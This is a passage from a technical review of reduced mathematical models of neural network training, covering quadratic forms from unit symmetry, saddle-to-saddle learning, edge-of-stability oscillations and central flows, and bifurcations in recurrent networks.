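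Howe's rule is empirical and isn't derived from an equation of motion. Halving the learning rate lengthened the interval between the component and the ability by a factor of 2.27, so the original rule would have failed. A reduced model should predict such a change from its coefficients, which is difficult if they have to be refitted for each network. In *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026), for example, the rate constant was about 0.36 for one transformer and 0.175 for another.

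A test should also compare the model with a simpler predictor. In the two-weight network with s = 0.3, extrapolating exponential growth from the product's values at t = 5 and t = 10 predicts half-height at about t = 19, close to the true 20.7. The normal form's main advantage is that it predicts both this time and the final height before training starts. In Howe's experiments, a threshold on the training loss ranked the runs as accurately as the component did, but its median lead was 50 steps, compared with 975 for the component, a difference that the correlation alone doesn't show.

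*Force without transmission* (2026) used the size of a gradient in the attention layers of damaged transformers to predict how long they would take to recover, and registered its predictions in advance. In the first test, the gradient ranked nine recovery times moderately well (a correlation of −0.67), but a simple alternative, the gap between the network's loss and that of a healthy network, did as well. In a second test, with a different kind of damage, the loss gap predicted recovery time better, with a correlation of 0.79 compared with −0.10 for the gradient.

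The most demanding test is to predict the effect of an intervention. In the two-weight network with s = 0.3, if weight decay is switched off at t = 10, the product should reach 0.1 at t = 16.7 instead of t = 20.7. A curve fitted to the first ten units of time cannot predict this change. In experiments on grokking, Howe found that the size of the weights gave useful warning of generalisation in ordinary runs, but the median warning time fell to zero when interventions held that size fixed.

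Xu's interventions provide a different kind of causal evidence. Disturbances that made training steps more order-dependent brought generalisation forward by about 32 per cent on the command task and about 50 per cent on a task with nested brackets, but had no such effect on modular arithmetic. Xu had no equation that predicted the size of these changes. A reduced model would have to predict them before the runs, including the lack of any speed-up on modular arithmetic.

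## Using the interchangeability of units to find the reduced variables

A forecast needs reduced variables that can be defined before the run, which rules out components fitted to a finished training path. A symmetry can supply such variables because it follows from the architecture alone. The most widespread symmetry in neural networks is the interchangeability of their parts. If two hidden units in a layer swap all their incoming and outgoing weights, the network still computes the same function. The same is true of attention heads in a layer, channels in a convolutional layer (each of which applies one small filter across an image), and experts in a mixture of experts, a layer that combines the outputs of several small networks.

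*Neural Quadratic Forms* (Ziyin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this symmetry to derive one formula that holds for all of these layers when the weights are small.

### The leading term at small weights

We call each interchangeable part a unit and write the weights of unit i as a vector wᵢ with p entries. For a fixed input x, we expand the layer's output f in powers of the weights around zero. Ziyin and colleagues assume that a unit whose weights are all zero also has zero gradient, whatever the weights of the other units. A tanh unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weight v satisfies this because it contributes v tanh(u·x) to the output, whose derivatives with respect to u and v are both zero when u and v are zero.

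The assumption removes the first-order terms. It also removes every second-order term that mixes two units, since changing one unit's weights cannot give a gradient to another unit that sits at zero. What remains at second order is one quadratic term per unit, and because the units are interchangeable, all these terms share the same coefficients:

f(W) = f(0) + Σ wᵢᵀ A(x) wᵢ + … = f(0) + Tr[W Wᵀ A(x)] + …

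Here W is the matrix whose columns are the vectors wᵢ, Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the dots stand for terms of third order and above. The structure matrix A(x) depends on the architecture and the input but not on the weights, so we can compute it before training.

For the tanh unit, the quadratic term is v(u·x), which is the original unit with its S-shaped curve replaced by a straight line. Other layers also simplify. An attention head, for example, compares a query computed from the current token with a key computed from each token in the context, and the match determines how much of that token's value the head copies. When the weights are very small, all the matches are nearly equal, so the head copies the average of the values.

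| Layer | Weights in the leading term | What the leading term computes |
|---|---|---|
| Two-layer network | Incoming and outgoing | A linear function of the input |
| Convolution with summed outputs | Filter and readout | A linear function of the sum of all image patches |
| Full attention | Value and readout | A linear function of the average token |
| Attention with fixed values | Query and key | A comparison of the current token with the variation among context tokens |
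| Mixture of experts | Routing and expert | The product of a linear routing signal and a linearised expert |

### A closed set of variables

The leading term depends on the weights only through M = W Wᵀ, a p × p matrix. Each entry of M multiplies two of a unit's weights together and adds the result over all units. Gradient flow on the weights is dW/dt = −HW, where H is a sum of structure matrices, each multiplied by twice the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on that example. It follows that

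dM/dt = −HM − MH

H depends only on the outputs, which depend only on M, so the equation is closed. If the first-order terms do not vanish, the reduced variables must also include the sum of the weight vectors. Ziyin and colleagues proved that the closure is also exact for finite training steps on random batches, and extended it to weight decay and momentum. In the two-weight network, the product ab alone did not determine its own rate of change, but M also contains a² and b².

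A closed description can still have many variables. A two-layer network with 20 inputs and one output has p = 21, so M has 231 distinct entries at any width. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in a standard image of a handwritten digit, M has 308,505 distinct entries, while a network with 20 hidden units has only 15,700 weights. The reduction is large when the network is wide or the data vary in few directions. If the columns of the structure matrices span k dimensions, a network with k + 1 units can give the same outputs on the training examples at every step, after a rescaling of A and the learning rate. With 20 inputs, a network with 22 units can therefore reproduce the training outputs of one with ten thousand, as long as the quadratic form is accurate.

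### One logistic curve for each mode

The equation for M simplifies further if the loss is the squared error and the structure matrices of all the training examples commute, which means that they share a set of eigenvectors. In that basis the outputs depend only on the diagonal entries of M. Each diagonal entry z is the strength of one mode, it is never negative, and it obeys

dzₖ/dt = zₖ (rₖ − Σⱼ Cₖⱼ zⱼ)

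This is the Lotka–Volterra system from ecology, where the z's are the populations of species that share a habitat. Here the growth rate rₖ measures how well mode k correlates with the target outputs, and Cₖⱼ measures how much modes k and j overlap across the training examples. Two modes slow each other's growth if their overlap is positive and speed it up if the overlap is negative.

If different modes do not overlap, each follows its own equation, dz/dt = z(r − Cz). The substitution q = 1/z turns this into a linear equation, dq/dt = C − rq. If z starts at ε, the solution is

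q(t) = C/r + (1/ε − C/r) e^(−rt)

and inverting it gives the logistic curve

z(t) = rε / (Cε + (r − Cε) e^(−rt))

The mode rises from ε to r/C and reaches half that height at

t = (1/r) ln(r/(Cε) − 1)

which is about (1/r) ln(1/ε) when ε is very small. Since z is a sum of squared weights, making the starting weights ten times smaller makes ε a hundred times smaller.

For example, with C = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁵, a strong mode with r = 1 reaches half height at t = 11.5 and a weak one with r = 0.5 at t = 21.6. The strong mode removes 80 per cent of the removable loss, and the weak mode removes the rest. With ε = 10⁻¹⁰ the times become 23.0 and 44.7, but each rise takes as long as before, so the steps look sharper on the scale of the whole run. Both modes come from a five-mode simulation by Ziyin and colleagues, in which gradient descent followed the logistic curves closely.

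Forecasting any mode after the first requires the overlaps between modes as well as their growth rates. If the two modes overlap with a coefficient of 0.3, the weak mode's growth rate drops from 0.5 to 0.2 once the strong mode has formed, and the weak mode reaches half height at about t = 33. With an overlap of 0.6, the rate becomes negative and the weak mode never forms, although it would have formed on its own.

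Commuting is also a strict condition. For a two-layer network with one output, multiplying out the structure matrices of two inputs shows that they commute only if the inputs are parallel, which rules out almost any real dataset. An appendix to *Neural Quadratic Forms* gives a more general theorem that covers such networks, but it requires starting weights already aligned with the modes and a suitable pattern of correlations in the inputs.

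The first mode is easier to forecast. While all the weights are small, the outputs are close to f(0), so H is nearly constant and can be computed from the data alone. M then grows fastest along the eigenvector of H with the most negative eigenvalue, at a rate of twice that eigenvalue's absolute value, whether or not the structure matrices commute.

### How many steps merge into a power law

The loss in large training runs often falls smoothly, roughly as a power of time. The same equations can produce such a curve if there are very many modes. Suppose the modes are numbered k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, that mode k has growth rate k^(−a), and that learning it removes an amount k^(−b) of loss, with b greater than 1. Measure time as τ = t/ln(1/ε), so that mode k switches on at about τ = kᵃ. By time τ the network has learned the modes up to number τ^(1/a). The loss that remains is the sum of k^(−b)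 over all later modes, and this sum is proportional to

τ^(−(b−1)/a)

For a = 0.8 and b = 2 the exponent is −1.25, so each doubling of training time reduces the remaining loss to 42 per cent of its previous value. Ziyin and colleagues simulated this case with 1,000 modes, and the loss followed the predicted slope until the modes ran out.

They also trained a tanh network with 64 hidden units, each receiving one fixed wave of a different frequency. The measured power-law exponents matched the predictions of about 1.33, 1 and 0.8 for three rates at which the inputs weaken with frequency. The units were not interchangeable because each was tied to its own frequency, so the experiment supports the logistic equations more than the symmetry argument. An ordinary tanh network trained on the raw input did not follow a power law.

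Ziyin and colleagues state that they assumed the power-law spread of growth rates rather than derived it. It is an open question whether realistic data and architectures produce such a spread. The result concerns how the loss changes over time within one run, so it does not explain how the final loss depends on the size of the model or the dataset.

### How long the quadratic form stays accurate

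The main test compared four architectures with their quadratic forms: a two-layer tanh network, a convolutional layer, attention with fixed values, and full attention with four heads. Ziyin and colleagues trained each with plain gradient descent, with momentum, and with Adam. The closure proof does not cover Adam, which rescales each weight's step. When the starting weights had a standard deviation of 0.01, the quadratic form tracked the original almost exactly in all twelve combinations, but at 0.2 the two visibly diverged.

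This test was favourable because a quadratic form had generated the target outputs. In a harder test, a tanh network with 20 inputs and weights of typical size 1 generated them. The target network's hidden units receive inputs of typical size 4.5, far outside the range where tanh is nearly linear. Although the trained network started with weights of 0.001, it matched its quadratic form for only the first 100 of 2,000 steps.

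Small starting weights are therefore not enough to keep the approximation accurate, because learning makes the weights grow. The straight-line approximation overestimates tanh by 0.3 per cent at an input of 0.1 and by 31 per cent at 1. How long the approximation lasts depends on how large the weights must become to fit the target. On the task of telling odd digits from even ones, with 4,000 images, the networks and their quadratic forms had indistinguishable loss and accuracy. The tanh network's quadratic form is a linear network, so the tanh network still seems to have been behaving almost linearly.

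### From one effective unit to the next

Zhang and colleagues start from the same symmetry, but their basic results do not require small weights. If two hidden units have equal weights, they receive equal gradients and stay equal, so the network behaves as though it had one unit fewer. The weight settings with this property form an invariant manifold, a surface that gradient flow never leaves once on it. A unit with zero response and zero outgoing weights also stays that way, which gives another such surface. Some activation functions add more of these surfaces. In ReLU networks without offsets, units with proportional weights stay proportional, and in linear networks every linear dependence among the units persists.

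On any of these surfaces the network has an effective width, the number of units needed to compute the same function. The surfaces also contain fixed points that come from smaller networks. For instance, take the best network with one hidden unit, duplicate the unit, and divide its outgoing weight between the two copies. The output is unchanged, and Zhang and colleagues show that the gradient is still zero. If two units can reach a lower loss than one, this point is usually a saddle.

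In saddle-to-saddle learning, training passes near these points one after another. The state stays for a while near a saddle where the network has, say, one effective unit. It then escapes close to the surface for two effective units, moves along that surface, and slows down near another fixed point, which is again a saddle if the task needs a third unit. The network thus learns the simplest solutions first. A simple solution has low rank in a linear network, few kinks in a ReLU network, few filters in a convolutional network, and few heads in an attention layer.

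Unlike a centre manifold, these surfaces are exact at any distance from the fixed point but are not guaranteed to attract nearby states, so two nearly equal units may well drift apart. The state stays near a surface only if some part of the weights grows much faster than the rest, and Zhang and colleagues found two mechanisms that can cause this.

In linear networks, the weight matrices acquire low rank because all the units grow along the strongest pattern in the data. If the starting weights have size 0.01 and the next pattern is half as strong, the weights along it have reached only about 0.1 when those along the strongest pattern reach 1. The lengths of the later plateaus depend on the gaps between the patterns' strengths. If all the strengths are equal, only the first plateau remains. Adding hidden units makes little difference.

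The starting weights cause it when each unit's response is quadratic in its incoming weights, as in linear self-attention, which is attention without the function that turns match scores into proportions. Growth then resembles dv/dt = v², which strongly favours whichever unit is ahead. If one unit starts at 0.01 and another at 0.005, the first reaches 1 at t = 99, when the second has only reached 0.0099. Under exponential growth, the first would still be only twice as large. A few units end up with all the weight, so Zhang and colleagues describe the result as sparse rather than low-rank. Plateaus still occur when all the patterns in the data are equally strong, but they are shorter with more heads because the largest starting values are closer together.

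The two mechanisms follow different timing laws. The output of linear self-attention multiplies three weights together, so it has no second-order term. Its structure matrix is therefore zero, and the (1/r) ln(1/ε) rule does not apply. Growth of the form dv/dt = v² instead gives a plateau whose length is proportional to 1/v₀, where v₀ is the initial value of v. Ziyin and colleagues saw plateaus in their experiments that the quadratic form does not explain, and they attribute them to terms of third order and above.

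Zhang and colleagues also found that a network can learn in stages without starting near a saddle. When they started a linear network with large, low-rank weights plus a small disturbance, the loss fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus. The distance of the starting weights from an invariant manifold therefore predicts whether learning will come in stages better than their size does.

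Both theories apply only partly to tanh networks. Near zero, these networks behave like linear ones, so all their units first line up with one pattern. But proportional units do not stay proportional once tanh begins to curve, so no surface leads the state to a saddle with one effective unit. Zhang and colleagues therefore expect that tanh networks do not generally learn from saddle to saddle. Their analysis of the motion covers only two-layer networks with linear or quadratic responses, and the evidence that ReLU networks and deeper networks move from saddle to saddle comes from simulations.

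### Older order parameters, and very wide networks

Physicists call quantities such as M order parameters. In 1995 David Saad and Sara Solla used them to study committee machines, two-layer networks whose outgoing weights are fixed. They trained one such network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher, and tracked the overlaps (inner products) between the weight vectors of their units. When there are many inputs, the overlaps obey closed equations. In these equations, the plateau occurs near an unstable fixed point where every student unit resembles every teacher unit equally, and it ends once small initial differences have grown. Saxe and colleagues later found explicit solutions for the linear networks they studied, and Ziyin and colleagues recover the two-layer case by changing the time scale.

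The number of overlaps grows with the square of the number of units, so the committee-machine equations are practical only for narrow networks. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, studied networks whose width and number of inputs grow together. They replaced the individual overlaps with averages over all pairs of units. Early in training, two kinds of average are enough, one for the linear part of the target and one for the quadratic part. This assumes that the individual overlaps follow a bell curve, which simulations supported. In networks with 400 hidden units and 100 inputs, the resulting equations tracked the loss down to a plateau for three common activation functions.

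The equations fail when specialisation begins, that is, when individual student units start to match individual teacher units. Before then, the student has learned the teacher's weights only up to a rotation that mixes the units. Zhou and colleagues found no closed description in a few variables for what follows, but they estimated when specialisation starts. Their estimate depends on q, the lowest degree above two that appears when the activation function is expanded in Hermite polynomials, a standard series suited to normally distributed inputs. At a fixed learning rate, the number of steps before specialisation grows as the width to the power 1 + q/2, apart from a logarithmic factor. For q = 3, doubling both the width and the number of inputs multiplies the number of steps by about 5.7. Simulations with q from 3 to 6 and up to 560 units agreed with the formula.

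### A control parameter without a critical setting

The quadratic form is an expansion about small weights, not a centre manifold. Its starting point, zero weights, is an ordinary saddle whenever some growth rate is positive. The closure of M also needs no spectral gap, because it comes from dropping the higher-order terms.

Weight decay can introduce a genuine critical setting. If it subtracts γM from the equation for M, a mode without overlaps obeys

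dz/dt = z(r − γ − Cz)

so r − γ acts as the control parameter, as s − β did in the two-weight network. In the example with r = 1 and r = 0.5, a decay of γ = 0.4 delays the strong mode from 11.5 to 18.3 and the weak one from 21.6 to 92. At γ = 0.6 the weak mode never forms. A centre manifold exists only at the thresholds, γ = 1 and γ = 0.5.

The starting scale ε affects when a mode forms but not its threshold. Ziyin and colleagues compare ln(1/ε) to the size of a physical system, which determines how sharp a phase transition looks but not which side of it the system is on. They leave a fuller treatment of r − γ to future work.

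### What the leading form leaves out of a circuit

The quadratic form is unusually useful for forecasting because its growth rates follow from the architecture, the data and the targets, without being fitted to a training run. It describes circuits much less well, because many of them consist largely of attention patterns. A circuit that copies a particular earlier token, such as an induction head, has to attend to that token and ignore the others, but in a full attention layer the leading form always averages over all the tokens.

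The query and key weights are missing because they first affect the output, through the attention pattern, at fourth order. The match scores are products of query and key weights, so they are second order. They affect the output only after being multiplied by the value and readout weights, whose product is also second order.

The timing of growth depends on whether the average token helps to predict the target. If it does, the value and readout weights grow first, and the query and key weights can grow once those are no longer small. If it doesn't, the second-order growth rate is zero and all four sets of weights have to grow together. With four equal weights of size c, the growth rate is then proportional to c³. For a growth coefficient of 1 and a start at 0.01, growth takes about 5,000 units of time, compared with about 5 for two weights in series. A forecast based on the leading form would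 miss this delayed growth.

Many theoretical studies of attention hold the values fixed, which brings the query and key weights into the leading term. This simplified model can describe how an attention pattern starts to form when the layer already has something useful to copy, but in ordinary training the values are learned too.

*Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) shows how much of the learning process the leading form omits. The paper trains a transformer with one attention layer and three heads on sequences in which each token depends on the previous twelve, whose positions fall into three groups of different importance. Attention was uniform at the start. By step 60, all three heads attended mainly to the most important group. By step 300, one head had moved to the next most important group, and by step 1,000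 each head attended mainly to a different group. The network learned each attention pattern at the same time as the transformation applied to the copied tokens.

When Yüksel and colleagues started all the heads of a simplified version of the network with exactly equal attention weights, it learned only the first pattern. This is expected from the symmetry between heads, since equal units form an invariant manifold. Their mathematical analysis of a related regression task leads to a tensor factorisation problem, a higher-order analogue of the matrix equation for M.

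Even where M is accurate, it does not show which units carry out a computation, which an interpretability researcher needs to know to locate a circuit. Any rotation that mixes the units leaves M unchanged, so the same M can describe a network in which one unit performs the whole computation and a network in which a hundred units share it. The closed equations for the wide networks of Zhou and colleagues have the same problem, since they stop working just when individual units take on distinct roles.

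Ziyin and colleagues list several standard components that also violate the theorem's assumptions: ReLU units, offsets, normalisation layers, and layers that apply a nonlinear function after summing their units. For example, if a normalisation layer rescales the summed output to a fixed size, the output no longer shrinks with the weights, so it cannot be expanded about zero. They propose extending the theory to third- and fourth-order forms and to many layers, and have started on the multi-layer case. With small starting weights, two quadratic forms in sequence tracked a four-layer tanh network and a two-layer attention model, while a single form did not.

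## Reducing training at learning rates beyond the stability limit

Gradient descent undergoes a flip bifurcation when the learning rate η times the sharpness λ exceeds 2, because each step multiplies a displacement along the direction of greatest curvature by 1 − ηλ. At ηλ = 2.1, a displacement of 1 becomes −1.1, then 1.21, and keeps growing in magnitude. This is the clearest case in which the textbook centre-manifold method applies directly to the weights.

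On a quadratic loss, the growth never stops, but neural networks at the edge of stability keep training with their sharpness near 2/η. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) documented this behaviour and found that the loss kept falling, though unevenly. Lowering the learning rate partway through training made the sharpness start rising at once, and it stopped only at the new, higher limit.

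### Deriving the flip and its coefficient

Take a single weight and let δ be its displacement from a minimum of the loss L. Expanding the gradient to third order turns one training step into

δ → −(1 + μ)δ + bδ² + cδ³

with μ = ηL″ − 2, b = −ηL‴/2 and c = −ηL⁗/6, all evaluated at the minimum. The displacement changes sign at every step, so it is easier to follow two steps at a time. At μ = 0 the quadratic terms cancel over two steps. For small μ, the leading terms are

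δ → (1 + 2μ)δ − 2Cδ³, where C = b² + c

Setting η = 2/L″ gives the flip coefficient:

C = (3(L‴)² − L⁗L″) / (3(L″)²)

If C is positive, the cubic term stops the growth and the weight settles into an oscillation of size √(μ/C). If C is negative, there is no small stable oscillation just past the limit, and the displacement keeps growing until higher-order terms become significant. A negative fourth derivative of the loss raises C because the curvature then decreases on both sides of the minimum. A nonzero third derivative of either sign also raises C.

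With many weights, the coefficient is −η/6 times the effective fourth derivative from the centre manifold calculation, except that the sum over directions now includes the steepest direction. Because of the minus sign, the correction that can make a pitchfork bifurcation abrupt makes this oscillation more stable.

### A worked example

The loss L = (u² − 1)²/4 has a minimum at u = 1. Gradient descent on it is the same as training the two-weight network with s = 1 and both weights equal to u. The second, third and fourth derivatives at the minimum are 2, 6 and 6, so the stability limit is η = 1 and the coefficient is (108 − 12)/12 = 8. At η = 1.02, μ is 0.04 and the predicted oscillation size is √(0.04/8) ≈ 0.07.

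Direct iteration ends up alternating between u ≈ 1.063 and u ≈ 0.923, displacements δ of +0.063 and −0.077 from the minimum. These values agree with the exact solution in *The Map Behind the Flow* (2026), where the two points have sum √(1 + 3/η) and product 1/η. Half the distance between them is 0.070, as predicted. The points are not centred on the minimum because the normal form uses a slightly curved coordinate x, with δ ≈ x − 1.5x². Converting back to δ gives +0.063 and −0.078.

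*State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) proves that this oscillation attracts nearby states for learning rates between 1 and √5 − 1, or about 1.236. Above that, the oscillation becomes unstable. Kalra, He and Barkeshli found in *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* that repeated period doubling leads to chaos in a two-layer linear network as the learning rate rises. The normal form describes only the first period doubling.

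### Oscillating across a surface of minima while drifting along it

When the minima form a surface, the steepest direction and the flat directions along the surface are all critical. Gan (2026), in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, handles this by separating motion across the surface from motion along it. This requires the Hessian at every minimum on the surface to have a single largest eigenvalue and to be zero only in directions along the surface.

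The state undergoes the flip just described in the direction across the surface. Every two steps also move it along the surface by −ηp² times the gradient of the sharpness, where p is the size of the oscillation, so the oscillation pushes the state towards flatter minima. The paper's main text gives this value for the drift and its appendix gives half of it, but the two-weight network matches the main text. In that network, each step multiplies the imbalance D = a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r², where r = ab − s is the error. The sharpness of a minimum is √(D² + 4s²), so it falls as D shrinks. At η = 0.9, an error that alternates between about 0.12 and −0.12 reduces D by 1.2 per cent per step.

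Gan's theorem applies to a minimum where the flip coefficient is positive and the sharpness changes along the surface. If η is exactly 2 divided by the sharpness at that minimum, gradient descent started close enough to it converges to some minimum on the surface. The classical theory guarantees convergence only when η is below this limit. The theorem gives no bound on how close the starting point must be, and networks usually reach the stability limit well before they get near a minimum.

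The paper also has a misprint in its one-dimensional formula, where the third derivative should be squared. Without the square, the worked example would give opposite answers for the wells at u = 1 and u = −1, although they are mirror images. Gan's *Product-Stability* (2026) has the correct expression, 3(l‴)² − l⁗l″, and calls it the product-stability α of a loss l. It proves that if α is positive at a minimum of l, gradient descent on l(xy) can converge from a start slightly beyond the limit. The result covers binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no classification.

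The same paper predicts the sharpness at which training ends, and a short calculation with two variables gives the same answer. Let q be the size of the oscillation in the product xy. Per step, q grows at the relative rate μ − Cq², while μ falls by 2η²(l″)²q². Both equations hold if Cq² = μ + η²(l″)²/C, so the oscillation dies out when μ reaches −η²(l″)²/C. The final sharpness is then

λ = 2/η − 3(l″)⁴η/α

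For l(z) = ln cosh z, which has l″ = 1 and α = 2 at its minimum, the predicted final sharpness at a learning rate of 0.1 is 19.85, just below the limit of 20. Every number used in this prediction is known before training. The prediction applies only when the learning rate is small and training starts slightly past the limit.

Positive product-stability is sufficient for a positive flip coefficient, but not necessary. The squared error has α = 0, yet the two-weight network trained on it has a flip coefficient of 16ηs²/λ², which is positive whenever s is not zero.

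*Dynamics of Gradient Descent with Large Step Size Near a Manifold of Flat Minima* (MacDonald and Vidal, 2026) derives a full normal form for squared-error problems with any number of outputs. The normal form combines a flip in the steepest direction, a drift towards lower sharpness along the minima, and contraction in all other directions. The outcome depends on λ*, the sharpness of the flattest minima nearby. If η is a little below 2/λ*, training converges to a minimum that is flat enough to be stable but not the flattest. At 2/λ*, it converges slowly to one of the flattest minima. Slightly above 2/λ*, it oscillates permanently around one of them, as in the worked example. The theory's assumptions hold for linear networks if the layers are wide enough and the target matrix has full rank and a single largest singular value.

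These results assume a positive flip coefficient. Gan notes that trained networks seem to have one, but that nobody has explained why. It is also unclear why the sharpness rises to the limit.

### Self-stabilisation while the loss is still falling

Away from the minima, the gradient of the loss keeps pushing the sharpness up. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, explain how the oscillation counteracts this. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and y the amount by which the sharpness exceeds 2/η. To leading order, one step gives

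x → −(1 + ηy)x

y → y + η(A − Bx²/2)

Here A measures how strongly ordinary descent raises the sharpness, and B is the squared length of the sharpness gradient. The x² term comes from the third derivative of the loss. At first x is tiny and y rises steadily. Once y is positive, x grows exponentially. When x² exceeds 2A/B, the sharpness starts to fall. Once y is negative, x shrinks and the cycle can begin again.

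A simple example is the valley L = hx²/2 − εh, where h is both the position along the valley and the curvature across it, so A = ε and B = 1. With η = 0.3 and ε = 0.01, descent raises h by 0.003 per step until it reaches the limit of 6.67. Oscillation in x then lowers h, which balances the rise when x oscillates with size about 0.14. Small cycles around this balance take about 150 steps.

To this order, the cycles neither grow nor die out. Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, added a term ζx³/2 to the valley and calculated what happens over longer times. The cycles shrink if 9ζ² is greater than 2 and grow if it is less. The flip coefficient across this valley is 9η²ζ²/4, so it must exceed η²/2 for the sharpness to settle. A positive coefficient is enough for Gan's theorem, where nothing pushes the sharpness up, but not here. Berthier's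 networks did settle when one eigenvalue was at the limit, and it is not yet known why.

The stabilisation can also come too late. In one of Berthier's simulations, no sideways force disturbed x, so x became extremely small before the sharpness reached the limit. The sharpness then rose far past the limit before the oscillation grew large enough to stabilise it, and the run diverged. The same delay occurs when a parameter drifts slowly through a pitchfork bifurcation.

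Damian and colleagues tested their equations on two image classifiers, one fully connected and one convolutional, and on a small transformer that classified sentences. The predicted loss and sharpness closely followed the real values. To make these predictions, they had to recalculate the coefficients along an idealised path that never exceeds the stability limit. Their theorem also assumes that only one eigenvalue is unstable.

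Often several directions are unstable at once. Farid measured several eigenvalues 5 to 14 per cent above 2/η in a small transformer, although the curvature along the steps was equal to 2/η. Berthier explains why the fluctuations persist in this case. With two unstable directions, a steady oscillation requires three quantities to stay constant (the two curvatures and the coupling between them), but only two amplitudes can be adjusted. In general no steady state exists, so the amplitudes keep changing.

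### Central flows and the average path

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, avoid following these fluctuations by predicting only the average path. If the weights oscillate along the steepest direction with mean square displacement σ², averaging the gradient gives

dw/dt = −η(∇L + σ²∇S/2)

where S is the sharpness and one unit of time is one training step. They find σ² by requiring the sharpness to stay at 2/η:

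σ² = −2(∇S · ∇L)/|∇S|²

This is the same balance as x² = 2A/B. The central flow is gradient flow without the part that would raise the sharpness. Below the limit, σ² is zero and the central flow is ordinary gradient flow. With several unstable directions, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ², and only one Σ keeps all the eigenvalues at or below the limit without oscillation in stable directions.

The derivation is informal, but the tests used real architectures. Cohen and colleagues trained a vision transformer to classify images at a learning rate of 0.01. Its sharpness reached the limit of 200 after about 2,900 steps, and a second eigenvalue reached it after about 3,600. The actual weights stayed close to the central flow but moved steadily further from ordinary gradient flow. When three directions were unstable, the central flow also predicted the average size of the oscillation in each.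 The smoothed training loss closely matched the loss along the central flow plus 1/η times the sum of Σ's diagonal entries. Other architectures gave similar results. The central flow was less accurate at very large learning rates and after large loss spikes, and it sometimes drifted away from the actual weights with cross-entropy loss.

Berthier used a formal expansion, not a proof, to show that the central flow should be exact in the limit where the valley is very steep compared with the slope along its floor. Two alternatives, *Rod Flow* (2026) and *Edge Flow* (2026), average only over neighbouring steps. Edge Flow therefore reproduces the sharpness rising past the stability limit and swinging back, which the central flow averages away. But Berthier found that the swings in such models often differ from the real ones in size or timing, so these models are only slightly more accurate overall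 than the central flow.

All these tests used the full training set at every step. Cohen and colleagues leave open the problem of finding a central flow for training on small random batches. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the self-stabilisation argument to such batches.

### Accurate predictions that name no computation

Judged by its predictions, this is one of the most successful uses of bifurcation theory in neural network training. The flip coefficient shows whether a given minimum can sustain a small oscillation and how large that oscillation will be, and the central flow predicts the average path and the average loss. But the central flow, though more accurate than gradient flow, is no smaller. It has as many variables as the network has weights, and following it requires the network's gradient and steepest directions throughout the run. The equations for x and y are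 much smaller, but their coefficients depend on the rest of the network. They also cannot predict when the sharpness will reach the limit, because they take its rise as given.

The result does not meet the interpretability standard. The variable x measures displacement along a direction of high curvature, and the theory does not identify a computation that the network does more of as x grows. Experiments by Song, Ahn and Yun also suggest that a growing circuit is unlikely to be found along such directions, since the loss stopped falling when training was confined to the directions of highest curvature.

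The theory may still help researchers who track circuits. Cohen and colleagues found that a network's answer on a single example fluctuated widely along the actual training path but changed steadily along the central flow. A measurement from one saved copy of the network could therefore reflect the oscillation as well as the circuit, and averaging the weights over nearby steps would reduce the oscillation's effect.

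*Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) found a critical step size in a two-variable model. Training stays close to gradient flow below this step size and enters the edge of stability above it. The paper connects the edge of stability to the learning of threshold neurons, which respond only when their input passes a certain level. The step size may therefore affect whether a network learns this computation, but the size of the training oscillation does not measure how much of it the network has learned.

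## Reducing learning when a recurrent network's activity changes type

A recurrent network's weights stay fixed while it processes an example and change only between training steps. A combination of the weights can therefore act as an external control parameter for the network's activity, unlike the sharpness at the edge of stability, which depends on the state. The reduced variable is also easier to interpret, because it describes the activity that carries out the task.

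### A memory that needs a new attractor

The single unit from earlier updates its activity h to tanh(wh) at each step. A cue sets h to 0.5 or −0.5, and 50 steps later the unit's activity has to show which cue it received. At w = 0.9, activity that starts at 0.5 decays to 0.002 by then, which a little noise would hide. At w = 1.1, the unit has two attractors (states that nearby activity settles into), at about 0.50 and −0.50, so it can hold the cue indefinitely. Training that starts at w = 0.9 therefore has to cross the pitchfork bifurcation at w = 1 to give the unit a lasting memory.

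Gradient descent changes w very little where the final activity barely responds to w. For the positive cue, the derivative of the final activity with respect to w is 0.1 at w = 0.9, 4.4 at w = 1 and 2.1 at w = 1.1. A small training step changes the final activity in proportion to the square of this derivative, because the derivative scales both the change in w and the effect of that change on the activity. For the same error and learning rate, a small step at w = 1 therefore changes the final activity about 1,800 times as much as one at w = 0.9.

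Larger networks can also depend on a few slow directions for their memory. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports that, in a network that judges whether a review is positive or negative, the slowest mode persisted for about 1,000 words and the next two for about 100. Nearly all the others faded much faster.

In *The Global Empirical NTK*, Hazelden, Driscoll and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to reproduce a point on a circle after a delay. A network with standard starting weights lacked the attractors it needed. Its activity died out in the response period, once the input was gone, and plain gradient descent learned only one of the three patterns in the target output. Each weight's gradient depends on the activity that the weight multiplies, so without activity in the response period, errors there contribute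 little to the gradient. A second network, which started with five nonzero attractors, learned the whole task steadily. The first network also succeeded when they switched to an optimiser that rescales the updates, and new activity appeared at around step 750.

The loss can drop suddenly without an attractor forming. Dinc and colleagues trained a network to report one of two cues after a delay. Its loss first dropped suddenly when two attractors appeared, one for each answer, but the network then answered too early. The second drop came when ghosts formed and delayed the answers. A simpler network, which only had to switch on after a delay, had one fixed point throughout training, and its loss still dropped suddenly.

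### The link between bifurcations and loss jumps

The idea that bifurcations disrupt the training of recurrent networks goes back to 1992, when Kenji Doya pointed out that a single unit can pass through a fold during learning and its output can then jump past the target. Later studies differed on how often this matters, and one found no link between bifurcations and jumps in performance. In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023), Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues proved a link for networks of ReLU units.

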